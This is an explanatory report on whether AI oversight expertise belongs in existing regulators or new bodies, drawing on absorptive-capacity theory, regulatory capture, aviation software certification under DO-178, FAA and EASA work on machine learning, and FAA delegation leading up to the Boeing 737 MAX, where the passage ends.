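# Placing AI expertise in existing safety and oversight bodies or in new ones

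## What an overseer needs to judge a new technology

Governments control dangerous activities through oversight bodies, which are public institutions that can examine, approve, restrict or investigate an activity whose failure could kill many people or do comparable harm. Aviation authorities approve aircraft designs, nuclear regulators license reactors, and medicines agencies clear medical devices for sale. Each body developed around a particular kind of engineering, which its staff know well. They struggle when the industry adopts a technology they never learned to judge. This happened in the second half of the twentieth century, when computer software came into use in aircraft, power stations and hospital equipment. Artificial intelligence (AI) is now entering the same places, and some of it consists of general-purpose systems that fall outside every older regulator's field.

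A government in that position has four broad choices. It can place an expert unit, a group of specialists in the new technology, inside the existing body. It can set up a shared expert pool, a group of specialists that serves several oversight bodies and leaves the decisions to them. It can rely on a supervised industry body, which companies run and pay for, and which writes and enforces rules for its members under the supervision of a public regulator. In the United States, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority regulates stockbrokers in this way, supervised by the Securities and Exchange Commission. Or the government can found a new body mainly to oversee the new technology, with its own leadership, budget and legal powers.

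Where an AI authority sits and who works for it are separate questions. The *AI Governance Authority Options Memo* (2023), from the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, treats them separately. The authority could be a standalone agency, an office inside an existing department, or a unit close to the President. Any of these could employ only permanent staff, or keep a small permanent core and add rotating fellows, outside contractors or a government-funded research centre. Regulators would share the research centre, sending it AI tools to review and making the final decisions themselves after receiving its recommendations. A new agency that relies on contractors may well have less AI expertise than an old one with twenty good engineers.

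### Four needs

Whatever its form, an overseer needs legal power to demand changes or stop the activity, access to information that shows how the technology behaves, the technical judgement to interpret that information, and independence from both the industry and political pressure. Most of these requirements are long established in nuclear safety. *GSG-13 Functions and Processes of the Regulatory Body for Safety*, a 2018 guide from the International Atomic Energy Agency, calls for a regulator with a basis in law, independence, full resources and technical competence. The guide lists resources separately, but they pay for the technical judgement and, where the funding is secure, provide some of the independence.

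An invented case shows how the four depend on one another. Suppose a company wants to run passenger ferries steered by software that has a fault: if a position sensor fails in a strong cross-current, the ferry turns towards the quay. The ferry will sail with this fault if the maritime regulator lacks any one of the four. If the regulator has good software engineers, every test log and an independent director, but the law covers only hulls and lifeboats, the engineers can find the fault and write to the company, but the regulator can't stop the ferry. If it has the legal power but lacks access, the company can send a summary of 300 successful dockings that omits the run in which the sensor failed, and the engineers will approve the ferry on that evidence. If it has power and full access but no software engineers, nobody on the staff will understand the log that shows the fault. And if it has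 the power, the logs and the engineers, but the transport minister has promised the service by summer or the director hopes for a seat on the company's board, the regulator won't act on the engineers' report.

A weakness in any one of these four needs makes an agency less effective overall, and an agency that lacks one entirely is ineffective even if it is excellent on the other three. A large staff or a strong statute is therefore poor evidence of effectiveness on its own.

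A law can give an overseer power and access, but not technical judgement. The best-known explanation for this comes from research on companies.

### Absorptive capacity

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, asked why some firms profit from outside discoveries and others do not. They argued that a firm's ability to recognise the value of new knowledge, assimilate it and apply it, which they called absorptive capacity, depends largely on what the firm already knows. They drew on research in individual psychology, which found that people learn new things more easily when they can relate them to what they already know. In one experiment they cite, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than students who learned LISP as their first language.

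An organisation's capacity depends on how well its employees share knowledge, as well as on their individual capacities. When outside knowledge is very different from what the staff know, a few people tend to become "gatekeepers", who follow developments elsewhere and explain them to colleagues. Five AI specialists in an agency of a thousand mechanical engineers, for example, are useful only as far as the engineers can understand them. Cohen and Levinthal add that a single gatekeeper serves an organisation badly when technology changes fast and unpredictably, because nobody can know in advance which department will need which information. They favour exposing a broad range of staff to outside developments.

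Cohen and Levinthal considered whether an organisation could buy the expertise it lacks by hiring people, using consultants or acquiring whole companies. They thought all three were of limited use where the knowledge has to fit closely with the organisation's other work. Much of what makes an expert useful is unwritten knowledge of how the organisation runs and what its problems are, which people acquire only by working there. An existing regulator therefore cannot become competent in AI by signing a contract, and a new body staffed with AI researchers may not know how a hospital ward handles alarms.

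The worst outcome is what Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". A firm that does not invest early in a fast-moving field fails to notice the signs that the field has become important, so it sees no reason to invest later. As they put it, "the firm needs to have some absorptive capacity already to value it appropriately." The cost of catching up also rises, because each step of learning builds on the one before, and the firm may stay out even after it has understood its mistake.

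A regulator without AI specialists faces the same problem in routine work such as hiring and reviewing reports. It might have to choose between an applicant with a famous publication record in image recognition and one who has spent ten years testing safety-critical software. It does not know which it needs, so it goes by degrees and reputation. Or a contractor might report that a diagnostic system is right 99 per cent of the time. Someone with modest training would ask whether the test patients resembled the patients it will be used on. Without such a person, the agency can check little more than whether the report arrived on time.

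The theory needs care when applied to regulators. Cohen and Levinthal wrote about firms and tested their predictions on research spending. *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines* counts more than 10,000 publications that cited the concept in its first twenty years, but that count doesn't show whether the theory holds for government agencies. The problem may be milder for a regulator, which has to check a design but need not invent one. It may also be worse, because a firm that has missed a technology finds out when it loses customers, while a regulator has no customers to lose and may first find out from an accident.

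### Capture

A regulator that cannot judge a technology itself must rely on someone else's judgement, and the people who know the most usually work for the industry. The political scientist Nolan McCarty built a formal model of this situation in *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (2017). In the model, a legislature decides whether to let an agency regulate a firm. The firm knows what different policies would do, but the agency can learn this only by watching the firm's efforts to regulate itself. As the field becomes more complex, the outcome moves closer to what the firm wants, even without bribery. If the agency wants something different from the firm, the firm also puts less effort into regulating itself, for fear that the agency will use the results against it. This second result bears on any supervised industry body. Both results assume that the agency has no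 other way to learn, and in-house specialists are meant to provide one.

Capture is a regulator's drift towards serving the industry it oversees. Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, predicted it in 1892. He advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law that created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first national railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's wish for supervision and would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in *Preventing Regulatory Capture* that the letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the matter expected, though scholars have quoted it ever since as proof of capture.

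Their own definition is much stricter. An industry has captured its regulator when it deliberately and consistently turns regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. To establish this, a critic has to state what the public interest would require, in terms that evidence could refute; show that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest; and show that the industry deliberately pushed for the move, hard enough to have plausibly caused a good part of it. Most accusations leave out this last step, but an industry may also gain from a rule by accident or because the rule is a good one.

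Carpenter and Moss also distinguish weak capture from strong capture. Under weak capture, the industry's influence removes some of the benefit of regulation, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Strong capture leaves the public worse off than no regulation would, or calls for replacing the agency and its policy. Capture can also either tighten or loosen rules. Economists in the 1970s worried about rules that shut out competitors. In recent decades the more common complaint has been what Carpenter and Moss call corrosive capture, in which firms get rules weakened or left unenforced. Corrosive capture is the greatest concern for an overseer of dangerous technology, though a licence that only the largest AI companies could afford would also shut out competitors.

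In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim to review how it had supervised banks before the financial crisis. According to ProMarket, a publication of the University of Chicago's Stigler Center, Beim described supervisors who deferred to the banks and so looked less aggressively for problems. None of them seemed to be after money; prestige and social ties appeared to matter more. Scholars call this cultural capture. Under the Carpenter and Moss test, it would not count as capture unless someone showed that the banks had set out to produce the deference. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test will miss some real cases because they think false alarms are far more common. That is reasonable for historians assigning blame, but the test is less useful for someone designing an agency, because deference lets faults through whether or not anybody planned it.

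Political pressure on regulators often comes indirectly from industry. Carpenter and Moss list models in which a regulator wants to serve the public but backs down because the industry threatens political or legal retaliation. Keeping officials at a distance from companies gives them little protection if a company can reach their superiors.

### What past cases are worth for AI

Earlier technologies are relevant to AI partly because many of the same institutions are involved, and partly because the problems are similar: companies hold most of the knowledge, tests cannot fully establish that the product is reliable, and the examiners trained in other fields. But the software in a flight computer has a fixed job and consists of instructions that an examiner can read. A general-purpose AI model may be used by both a hospital and a bank, and its behaviour comes from training on data, so an examiner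 cannot trace it to a line of code. The older cases are therefore a better guide to hiring, access and independence than to methods of testing.

The choice of cases is a problem in itself. Anderson-Samways, Delaney and colleagues (2024), in *AI-relevant regulatory precedents*, a study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, observed that earlier authors had largely picked their precedents by intuition. They searched all US federal agencies for which they could find data and scored them on five variables:

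- intensity: how often words such as "shall" and "must" occur in the agency's regulations;
- expertise: the share of its employees with a doctorate;
- enforcement: its fines since 2000 against companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms;
- risk assessment: how often its regulations use terms from a list on that subject;
- uncertainty assessment: the same kind of count, with terms such as "fault tree" and "sensitivity analysis".

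Anderson-Samways and colleagues averaged the scores and picked out regulators in the top five per cent. The Environmental Protection Agency came first, with nearly twice the score of the Federal Reserve in second place. Several financial regulators followed. The agencies responsible for aviation, nuclear power, medical devices and defence also made the list. The table gives the reported percentile ranks for seven of the agencies.

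| Agency | Intensity | Expertise | Enforcement | Risk | Uncertainty | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental Protection Agency | 100 | 96 | 98 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Federal Reserve | 93 | 99 | 86 | 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | 96 | 73 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 99 |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | 97 | 88 | 48 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | 98 | no data | 90 | 95 | 0 | 97 |
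| Federal Aviation Administration | 98 | no data | 78 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| Department of Defense | 97 | 77 | no data | 95 | 95 | 95 |

The FDA scored zero because its regulations contain none of the listed terms, even though the agency routinely weighs uncertain evidence from clinical trials. Three of the five experts whom Anderson-Samways and colleagues interviewed raised this weakness, that the wording of rules is a poor record of an agency's daily work. Fines are a similarly incomplete measure, because the FDA generally makes companies stop selling a dangerous product instead of fining them. A doctorate in toxicology also doesn't help someone judge software. The study had a sixth variable, attention to rare but catastrophic risks, which arguably matters most for advanced AI. The study dropped it because the experts who rated its search terms agreed no more often than chance would predict.

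Of the four needs, the scores give some indication of legal power and a little of technical judgement. They do not cover access to information or independence, and they do not measure success. Anderson-Samways and colleagues say that they were looking for agencies worth studying and were not endorsing any of them, and they considered only the United States.

Success is hard to see because the written record concentrates on disasters. The Boeing 737 MAX crashes were investigated at length, but nobody reads about the thousands of approvals that passed without incident. Christopher Carrigan and Cary Coglianese, in an argument summarised in The Regulatory Review's *Assessing Regulations in the Wake of Disaster*, warn that a disaster does not by itself show that regulation failed. Any rule short of a ban leaves some risk, so some harm will eventually occur even when the system is working as intended.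 Reforms that politicians write after a disaster tend to rest on incomplete facts and whatever proposals already existed.

After the American housing collapse, the Gulf of Mexico oil spill and the Fukushima nuclear accident, commentators blamed regulators that had other missions to balance against safety. *Structured to Fail* (Carrigan, 2017) later tested this view by comparing 144 federal agencies, which ran 1,062 programmes between them, according to a review from the Cato Institute. Regulators with several missions scored 32 per cent lower than other regulators on the government's own performance ratings, which supports the commentators' concern. But Carrigan also found that keeping the missions together can sometimes be better than splitting them, so the lower ratings alone do not justify a split.

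The two industries with the most famous regulatory failures also have strong safety records. American passenger airlines went almost sixteen years, from February 2009 to January 2025, without a crash that killed more than a handful of people, and there is no confirmed case of radiation from a commercial power reactor in the United States killing a member of the public. It is uncertain how much credit the regulators deserve, because airlines and power companies have their own reasons to avoid accidents, and accidents are so rare that a few years without one prove little about any one rule. Still, these records count against the conclusion, which the inquiries alone would suggest, that the Federal Aviation Administration and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were bad at their jobs.

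## How aviation regulators made software examinable

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of an American airliner before it can carry passengers. Until the 1970s its engineers mostly examined metal, hydraulics and wiring, and they had good methods for all three. Pumps, for example, wear out, so a manufacturer can run a hundred of them until they break, calculate how often one fails, and install two backups so that losing all three on one flight is very unlikely. Then computers began to control engines and autopilots. In the Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, the pilot's stick sent commands to computers, which moved the control surfaces.

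A program's faults are in every copy from the first day rather than developing through wear, and a fault has no effect until the aircraft meets the combination of inputs that triggers it. Loading the same program on a second computer gives no protection against these faults, because both computers will go wrong on the same inputs at the same moment. The faults also can't be counted the way broken pumps are, because programmers fix the ones they know about.

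### Why testing was not enough

Regulators want each failure that could destroy an aircraft to occur less than once per billion flight hours, a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure comes from rough arithmetic. Airliners once had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of these, a rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators assumed that about a hundred different failures could destroy an airliner, and divided that rate among them.

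A manufacturer can't show by testing that software meets this target. If a program fails at a constant rate λ, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁹, a tester needs a run so long that a program failing at exactly that rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through it:

T = −ln(0.05) / 10⁻⁹ ≈ 3 billion hours

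That is about 340,000 years without a failure for one unit, or 34 years for 10,000 units running side by side. If a unit does fail, the programmers fix the fault, but the fixed program is a new one, so strictly speaking its test record starts again at zero. The world's airliners together fly roughly 100 million hours a year, so all of them would have to run the same program for about thirty years.

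Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, made this argument for NASA with a stricter example, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight. They calculated that the first failure would take an average of 1.14 million years to appear with one unit and 114 years with 10,000.

They also examined the most likely ways around the problem. One was to track how fast a program improves as programmers remove its faults, and extrapolate. In an earlier experiment, one program had failed on 98 per cent of its inputs after the first fix and less than 0.1 per cent after the sixth. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years of testing. Another idea was to have separate teams write separate versions of a program,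 so that the correct versions could outvote a faulty one. The reliability calculation then depends on the versions failing independently, which no experiment can confirm at such low failure rates.

Slow systems are an exception. By Butler and Finelli's method, a program that receives one input a month needs only 16 days of testing if testers can check each input in a tenth of a second. The exception doesn't cover a flight control computer, which receives ten or more inputs a second. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, likewise concluded that only fairly modest levels of reliability can be claimed with scientific justification.

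### Judging the process instead

The industry responded with process assurance, in which a product whose reliability nobody can measure directly is accepted because the company developed it by a prescribed and documented process. In 1982 RTCA, an American association whose committees bring together manufacturers, airlines and government staff, published a standard for aircraft software called DO-178. RTCA revised it in 1985, 1992 and 2011, and wrote the current edition, DO-178C, jointly with EUROCAE, its European counterpart.

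The FAA was one of the participants in the committees that wrote DO-178. It issued guidance accepting the standard as one way for a company to show that its software meets the regulations. Companies may propose another way, though few do. The European regulator accepts the same standard, so a manufacturer can do the work once for both markets.

Ground spoilers illustrate the process. These panels on top of the wing rise after landing, so that the wing stops producing lift and the aircraft's weight presses the tyres onto the runway.

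The company's engineers first classify the hazard by asking what would happen if the spoilers failed in each possible way, including by rising in flight. In 1970 the spoilers of an Air Canada DC-8 rose just before landing at Toronto, and all 109 people aboard died. The engineers therefore classify this failure as catastrophic.

The classification determines the software's assurance level, and the level determines how many objectives the company must meet. An objective is something it has to demonstrate, for instance that the code complies with the design. DO-178C has these requirements:

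| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | 30 | Every statement, every decision, and each condition within a decision |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | 18 | Every statement and every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

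The next step is traceability. The engineers break the requirements for the whole aircraft into requirements for the software, then into more detailed ones, and finally into code. They record every link, so a reader can trace any line of code back to its requirement, or any requirement forward to its code. The company must remove or explain any line that has no requirement behind it.

The engineers then write tests from the requirements, run them, and measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. Code that never ran points to a missing test, a missing requirement, or code that shouldn't be there. At level A the measure is strict. Suppose the spoilers rise if the pilot has armed them and either both landing-gear legs carry weight or the wheels are spinning fast. Three conditions have eight combinations, but four well-chosen tests are enough to show that each condition can change the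 result on its own:

| Pilot has armed spoilers | Both legs carry weight | Wheels spinning fast | Spoilers rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| No | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

The first two tests differ only in arming, the first and third only in weight on the legs, and the last two only in wheel speed.

For many of the objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking. At level A this applies to 30 of the 71.

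The FAA's software specialists reviewed the company's plans at the start, then its development and test records, and finally the completed file. An examiner might pick one requirement and follow it through the design, the code and the test results. The examiner has to know enough to notice when a team wrote its review records after the event, when a test merely repeats what the code does, or when a company has classified a hazard too low to save work. But the examiner doesn't need to know how to write a flight control program or estimate how often one will fail. The standard gave the FAA access to information by requiring companies to create and keep records, and it reduced the technical judgement the FAA needed to something its engineers could learn. Even so, the FAA left much of the checking to designees, company employees it had approved to do this work.

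### How well it worked

As far as is publicly known, investigators have never blamed a fatal airliner crash on code that departed from its written requirements. That is a very good record for more than forty years in which software came to control most of the aircraft. It is hard to say how much of this record is due to DO-178, because airliners also have backup computers, mechanical or electrical fallbacks, and pilots. The record also can't confirm that the software meets the target failure rate. With 95 per cent confidence, 100 million flight hours without a failure show only that the rate is below 3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is thirty times the target.

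Certified software can still contain faults. In 2015 the FAA ordered airlines to switch Boeing 787s off and on again at regular intervals because a software counter in the generator control units would overflow after 248 days of continuous power. All the units could then shut down at the same time, even in flight. Boeing had found the fault in a laboratory test.

Critics object that process evidence doesn't measure safety. Between level C and level A, the tolerable failure rate falls from about 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁹ per hour, a factor of 10,000. For level A, a company must meet nine more objectives than for level C, have 25 more objectives independently checked, and test the code more thoroughly. These precautions are sensible for more dangerous software, but nobody has shown that they make it 10,000 times more reliable. Ashmore (2014), writing from a British defence laboratory, warns in *The Utility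 and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that reliability can be measured in some cases, and that a company that merely follows a standard in those cases may miss chances to reduce the risk.

A more serious weakness is that the process checks the code against requirements that may themselves be wrong. On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in rain and a shifting wind. Its spoiler software had roughly the logic in the example above. The aircraft touched down fast, on its right wheels first, and the left wheels followed about nine seconds later. Until then the left leg carried no weight, and the wheels were not spinning fast enough on the wet runway, so the spoilers stayed down. The aircraft ran off the end of the runway and two people died. The software had met its requirements, as did MCAS, the flight control software involved in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

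No amount of tracing and coverage would have caught the Warsaw problem, because someone had to think of that landing while writing or reviewing the requirement. That takes knowledge of flying more than knowledge of software, which is a good argument for keeping software examiners close to the engineers and test pilots who know the aircraft.

### Why learned components fit badly

A neural network is a large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer adjusts during training until the outputs match the examples. To write a conventional program that recognises a runway in camera images, engineers would break the task into smaller requirements, such as finding two converging lines of a certain length, and write code for each. With a neural network, they collect thousands of pictures and train it on them, and nobody writes the smaller requirements. The FAA accepts in its *Roadmap for Artificial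 Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, that training breaks the links on which traceability depends. Individual weights have no requirements behind them, so an examiner can't trace a weight back to one.

Measuring code coverage also becomes almost useless for a neural network, because its code mostly multiplies and adds in the same order for every picture. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that a single test can exercise 100 per cent of the code. That test shows nothing about how the system will respond to a snow-covered runway.

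DO-178C is still useful for the program that reads the weights and does the arithmetic, which is ordinary software. A company can certify that this program does the arithmetic correctly, but that doesn't show whether the weights are any good. Their quality depends largely on the training pictures, so an examiner would have to judge whether the pictures cover the conditions the aircraft will meet. This is the problem of the wrong requirement again, but gaps are harder to see in 100,000 pictures than in a written requirement.

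### The FAA works case by case

The FAA was slow to start. Its AI safety roadmap came out more than four years after the first European one, as The Air Current noted. An outside advisory committee recommended work on the subject in 2022. The FAA created the post of chief adviser on machine learning that June and began writing the roadmap in May 2023, according to slides by that adviser (Pham, 2024, *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*).

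It commits the FAA to using its existing rules as far as they go, and to starting with uses where a failure would do little harm. It also separates "learned" systems, which stay fixed after training, from "learning" systems, which keep changing in service. The FAA can examine a learned system before approval and then examine each update. The FAA has no method for examining learning systems and has made them a lower priority.

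For now, the FAA settles with each applicant what evidence it will accept in an issue paper, a document that records how one project will show compliance. Collins Aerospace, an avionics manufacturer, used this process for a small neural network that suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot. The company chose it as an easy case, because the pilot can ignore the advice and the software is therefore only level D. Collins described the network, its intended operating conditions, the training data and method, and the test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper accepting that kind of evidence. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present the project as proof that existing procedures can handle learned components, but it proves this only for an advisory function at level D, the lowest level that has any objectives.

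Case-by-case work teaches the FAA a lot, but it is slow and makes it hard for other companies to plan. Congress is considering a bill on the approval of new kinds of aircraft, such as electric air taxis, that would require the FAA to publish a plan for improving the issue paper process (Inman, Fischer and colleagues, 2026, *Congress Seeks to Streamline Advanced Air Mobility Certification*). The FAA had intended to draft two general policy documents on AI by the end of 2024 and to set out its first settled positions on particular uses in early 2026. It does not appear to have issued any of them. On 28 September 2026, the FAA's *Aircraft Certification Service (AIR) Draft Policy Open for Comment* page listed no draft certification policy on any subject.

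The FAA is also paying for research into a replacement for traceability. Under this approach, called Overarching Properties, a company argues that it has correctly described what the system is meant to do, that the system does it, and that anything else the system does is harmless. Paul, Prince and colleagues tried it in a 2026 report for the FAA on an AI system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Making companies defend the description itself is, in principle, an improvement on DO-178. But an examiner would have to judge an argument instead of checking a list of objectives, which takes more expertise. The FAA considers harmlessness the hardest of the three claims to establish for AI.

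### Europe writes the rules first

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has worked in the opposite order, issuing general guidance before granting approvals. It sorts AI by how much is left to the human: systems that assist a person, systems that work with a person, and advanced automation that may run without human supervision. Its central idea is "learning assurance", which extends process assurance to the data and the training. The company must show that its data suit the conditions of use, record how it produced each version, and estimate how well the model will perform on new inputs.

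EASA published its first proposed AI rules in November 2025, partly to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act. EASA (2026) describes them as detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. Ryan (2026) reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that comments closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to them in September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to each field of aviation. In June 2026, EASA also released a third edition of its technical guidance for comment, covering advanced automation and systems that learn by trial and error.

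Both regulators hope to rely on a joint standard, as they do for ordinary software. EUROCAE and the American engineering society SAE International set up a committee for it in 2019. In August 2025 their *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) gave a target publication date of June 2026. In late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, due on 31 December, with supporting papers to follow in mid-2027. The first edition will cover only levels C and D, because the committee could not agree on anything for A and B. EASA also will not accept learned components at levels A or B for now.

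Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA thinks the draft concentrates too much on the development process and too little on the finished model. The FAA wants applicants to measure the model's expected error, the statistical confidence in its outputs, how far those outputs shift when an input changes slightly, and whether the data cover every valid input. This is a surprising position for the FAA, which for forty years had accepted process evidence because nobody could measure the software itself.

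The change makes sense at the lower levels. Demonstrating a rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, typical of level C, takes about 300,000 failure-free hours, which a thousand simulators could run in under two weeks. The result would be direct evidence about the model, though its value would depend on how realistic the simulated conditions were. Level A would still require 3 billion hours. A neural network at that level would lack both traceability and adequate testing, and neither regulator has a solution to that yet. In 2024 the FAA thought that agreed methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years.

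### The CSET study of the FAA

In *Governing AI with Existing Authorities* (July 2024), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used the FAA to test whether existing agencies can govern AI with the powers they have. Its procedure, designed for any sector, is to identify the legal powers that could apply to AI and then look for what is missing. The researchers applied it to AI on board commercial aircraft and in air traffic control, choosing aviation because it had long experience of automation and a large literature on its problems.

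*Don't Reinvent the Wheel to Govern AI*, an essay for the Council on Foreign Relations, explains why the FAA's legal authority was broadly sufficient. The law makes the FAA responsible for "prescribing minimum standards required in the interest of safety" for aircraft, engines and equipment, whether or not they contain AI.

The gaps were in how the FAA uses its authority. CSET's researchers concluded that the agency would have to update its procedures for software assurance, testing and evaluation, staff training, pilot licensing, cybersecurity and data management. They also identified two shortages they expected to find across the government. Agencies lack people who understand AI well enough to write and apply rules for it, and nobody has the standards and benchmarks needed to test whether an AI system is safe. CSET placed some hope in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which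 addressed both shortages, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

From this they argued that relying on existing agencies is the best strategy, at least in the near term. The agencies can act without waiting for Congress. They also know their industries, and teaching experts in many fields about AI is easier than training AI specialists in every field.

The history of DO-178 partly supports the argument. The FAA learned to oversee software without a separate software agency, and its knowledge of aircraft was useful throughout. However, it needed only modest software expertise because the industry had found a process that left records regulators could read. No equivalent exists yet for learned components, and teaching the FAA's engineers about AI will not produce one. By 2024 the agency had a chief adviser on machine learning and "several" certification specialists with AI experience.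 Those few people have to interpret the field for everyone else, a situation Cohen and Levinthal warned about for fast-moving technologies.

Aviation is also a favourable case, because the FAA has a broad statute and companies need its approval before they can sell anything. The CSET paper predicts that most regulators will find they have enough power too, but it covers only one. It acknowledges that some uses of AI may fall outside every agency's authority. It also acknowledges that a 2024 Supreme Court decision could weaken some of the powers it relies on, because courts no longer defer to agencies' readings of unclear laws.

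Air traffic control raises a separate difficulty because the FAA both runs and regulates it. *Bedford* (Daleo, 2026) reports that by November 2026 an AI-based planning system called SMART was active in all 22 of the FAA's en-route control centres, and that the agency was considering AI to help certify new aircraft. *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026) reports that House Democrats have asked for details of SMART's safety testing, staff training and oversight. To get its neural network approved, Collins had to convince an agency with no stake in the product, whereas the safety review of SMART inside the government falls to other offices of the agency deploying it.

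## Delegated certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

The designees who check software records under DO-178 are part of a wider practice called delegation, in which a manufacturer's own employees also check the aircraft's wings and brakes for the FAA. Few people outside the industry had heard of delegation until two nearly new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

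### How delegation works

American aviation agencies have used private examiners since the 1920s. In the 1940s they began appointing manufacturers' engineers as designees, who could approve parts of a design, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Reforms to Commercial Aircraft Certification* (2021). The agencies chose each designee individually, and government engineers supervised their work directly.

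In 2005 the FAA introduced Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which lets it authorise a whole company. The company sets up a unit, picks its members and manages them, while FAA staff mainly oversee how the unit works instead of supervising each engineer. Boeing received its authorisation in 2009, and by 2019 its unit had about 1,500 people.

The FAA and the company first agree on which regulations the aircraft must meet. The company then divides the work into certification plans, which set out how it will show that each part of the aircraft complies. For each plan, the FAA decides whether to retain the approvals or delegate them. If it retains them, an FAA engineer reads the evidence and decides whether the part complies. Otherwise, a member of the company's unit makes that decision. The FAA still issues the certificate for the whole design, and it can withdraw a delegation or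 overturn a unit's decision at any time.

The FAA's choice of what to retain depends heavily on what the company tells it early in the project. The FAA at first delegated 35 of the MAX's 93 plans, and it delegated more as its confidence in the design grew (Special Committee to review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, *Official Report of the Special Committee*, 2020). A second group of reviewers, from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, found it unclear how anyone selected the items to show to FAA staff. They noted that other authorities publish criteria, which typically cover how critical a feature is, how new it is, and what past experience suggests (Joint Authorities Technical Review, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System*, 2019).

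The FAA delegates because industry has the knowledge and far more people. Its office for overseeing Boeing had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and it assigned two technical staff to each of Boeing's five aircraft families. To do all the work itself, the FAA would have to hire much of Boeing's engineering department, and the recruits' knowledge would start to go out of date once they stopped designing aircraft. The FAA says that designees handle routine tasks so that its own engineers can concentrate on new technology and the most critical systems, but in the 1980s it often did the reverse.

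### Warnings in 1980 and 1993

After an airliner accident killed 273 people in 1979, the Secretary of Transportation asked for a review of FAA certification. A committee under the National Academy of Sciences reported in 1980 that delegation was sound, but warned that FAA staff were falling so far behind the designees that the agency's oversight was becoming superficial. It wanted the FAA to hire 20 to 30 experts in the more complex technologies.

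Thirteen years later, little had improved, according to *Aircraft Certification* (Mead, 1993), testimony to Congress from its audit office, now called the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Between 1980 and 1992, the number of designees working on new airliners rose from 299 to 1,287, while the number of FAA engineers and test pilots rose from 89 to 117. The FAA had delegated 70 to 75 per cent of certification work in the early 1980s, and it delegated 95 per cent for the Boeing 747-400, which it approved in 1989.

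The 747-400 had a new flight management system, a computer that handled navigation and monitored other equipment. FAA engineers did not understand it, so they left its approval entirely to Boeing's designees. They also knew very little about ten other systems, including the brakes, and delegated key analyses that the FAA had kept on earlier projects. The agency was delegating the work from which its staff could have learned the new technology, which is how Cohen and Levinthal's lockout begins.

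Training did not fill the gap. Of the 12 FAA engineers responsible for approving aircraft software in Seattle and Los Angeles, one had attended a software course in the previous three fiscal years. Experienced staff were also leaving, because engineers had to move out of certification to be promoted. The share of engineers in Seattle's systems branch with at least six years of certification experience fell from 58 per cent in 1987 to about 17 per cent by 1993.

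The FAA did have an in-house expert programme, founded in 1979. The agency identified a need for 23 specialists, authorised 11 positions and filled eight. Nobody had to consult them. One specialist learned from a contact in industry that Boeing's proposed 777 had no "crack stoppers", devices that keep cracks in the fuselage from growing to a dangerous size, and intervened. The FAA engineer on the project had not asked for help because she believed there was no problem. GAO's *Aircraft Certification* (1993) recommended that the FAA reassess how many specialists it needed and involve them early. The FAA decided it needed 18 and had hired two more by July 1996, and GAO marked the recommendation as implemented.

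Mead nevertheless thought that the process generally produced safe aircraft, and gave most of the credit to the manufacturers. Investigators established the cause of 122 accidents that destroyed an airliner between 1983 and 1992. Failures of design, systems or structure caused 16 of them, and crew errors caused 84. It was unclear how much the FAA's staff added to safety. An independent check is most valuable when the manufacturer makes a serious design mistake, and such mistakes were rare for many years.

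### What MCAS did

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing had to mount them differently, which changed how the aircraft handled when its nose was high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models (FAA, *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report*, 2022). MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail.

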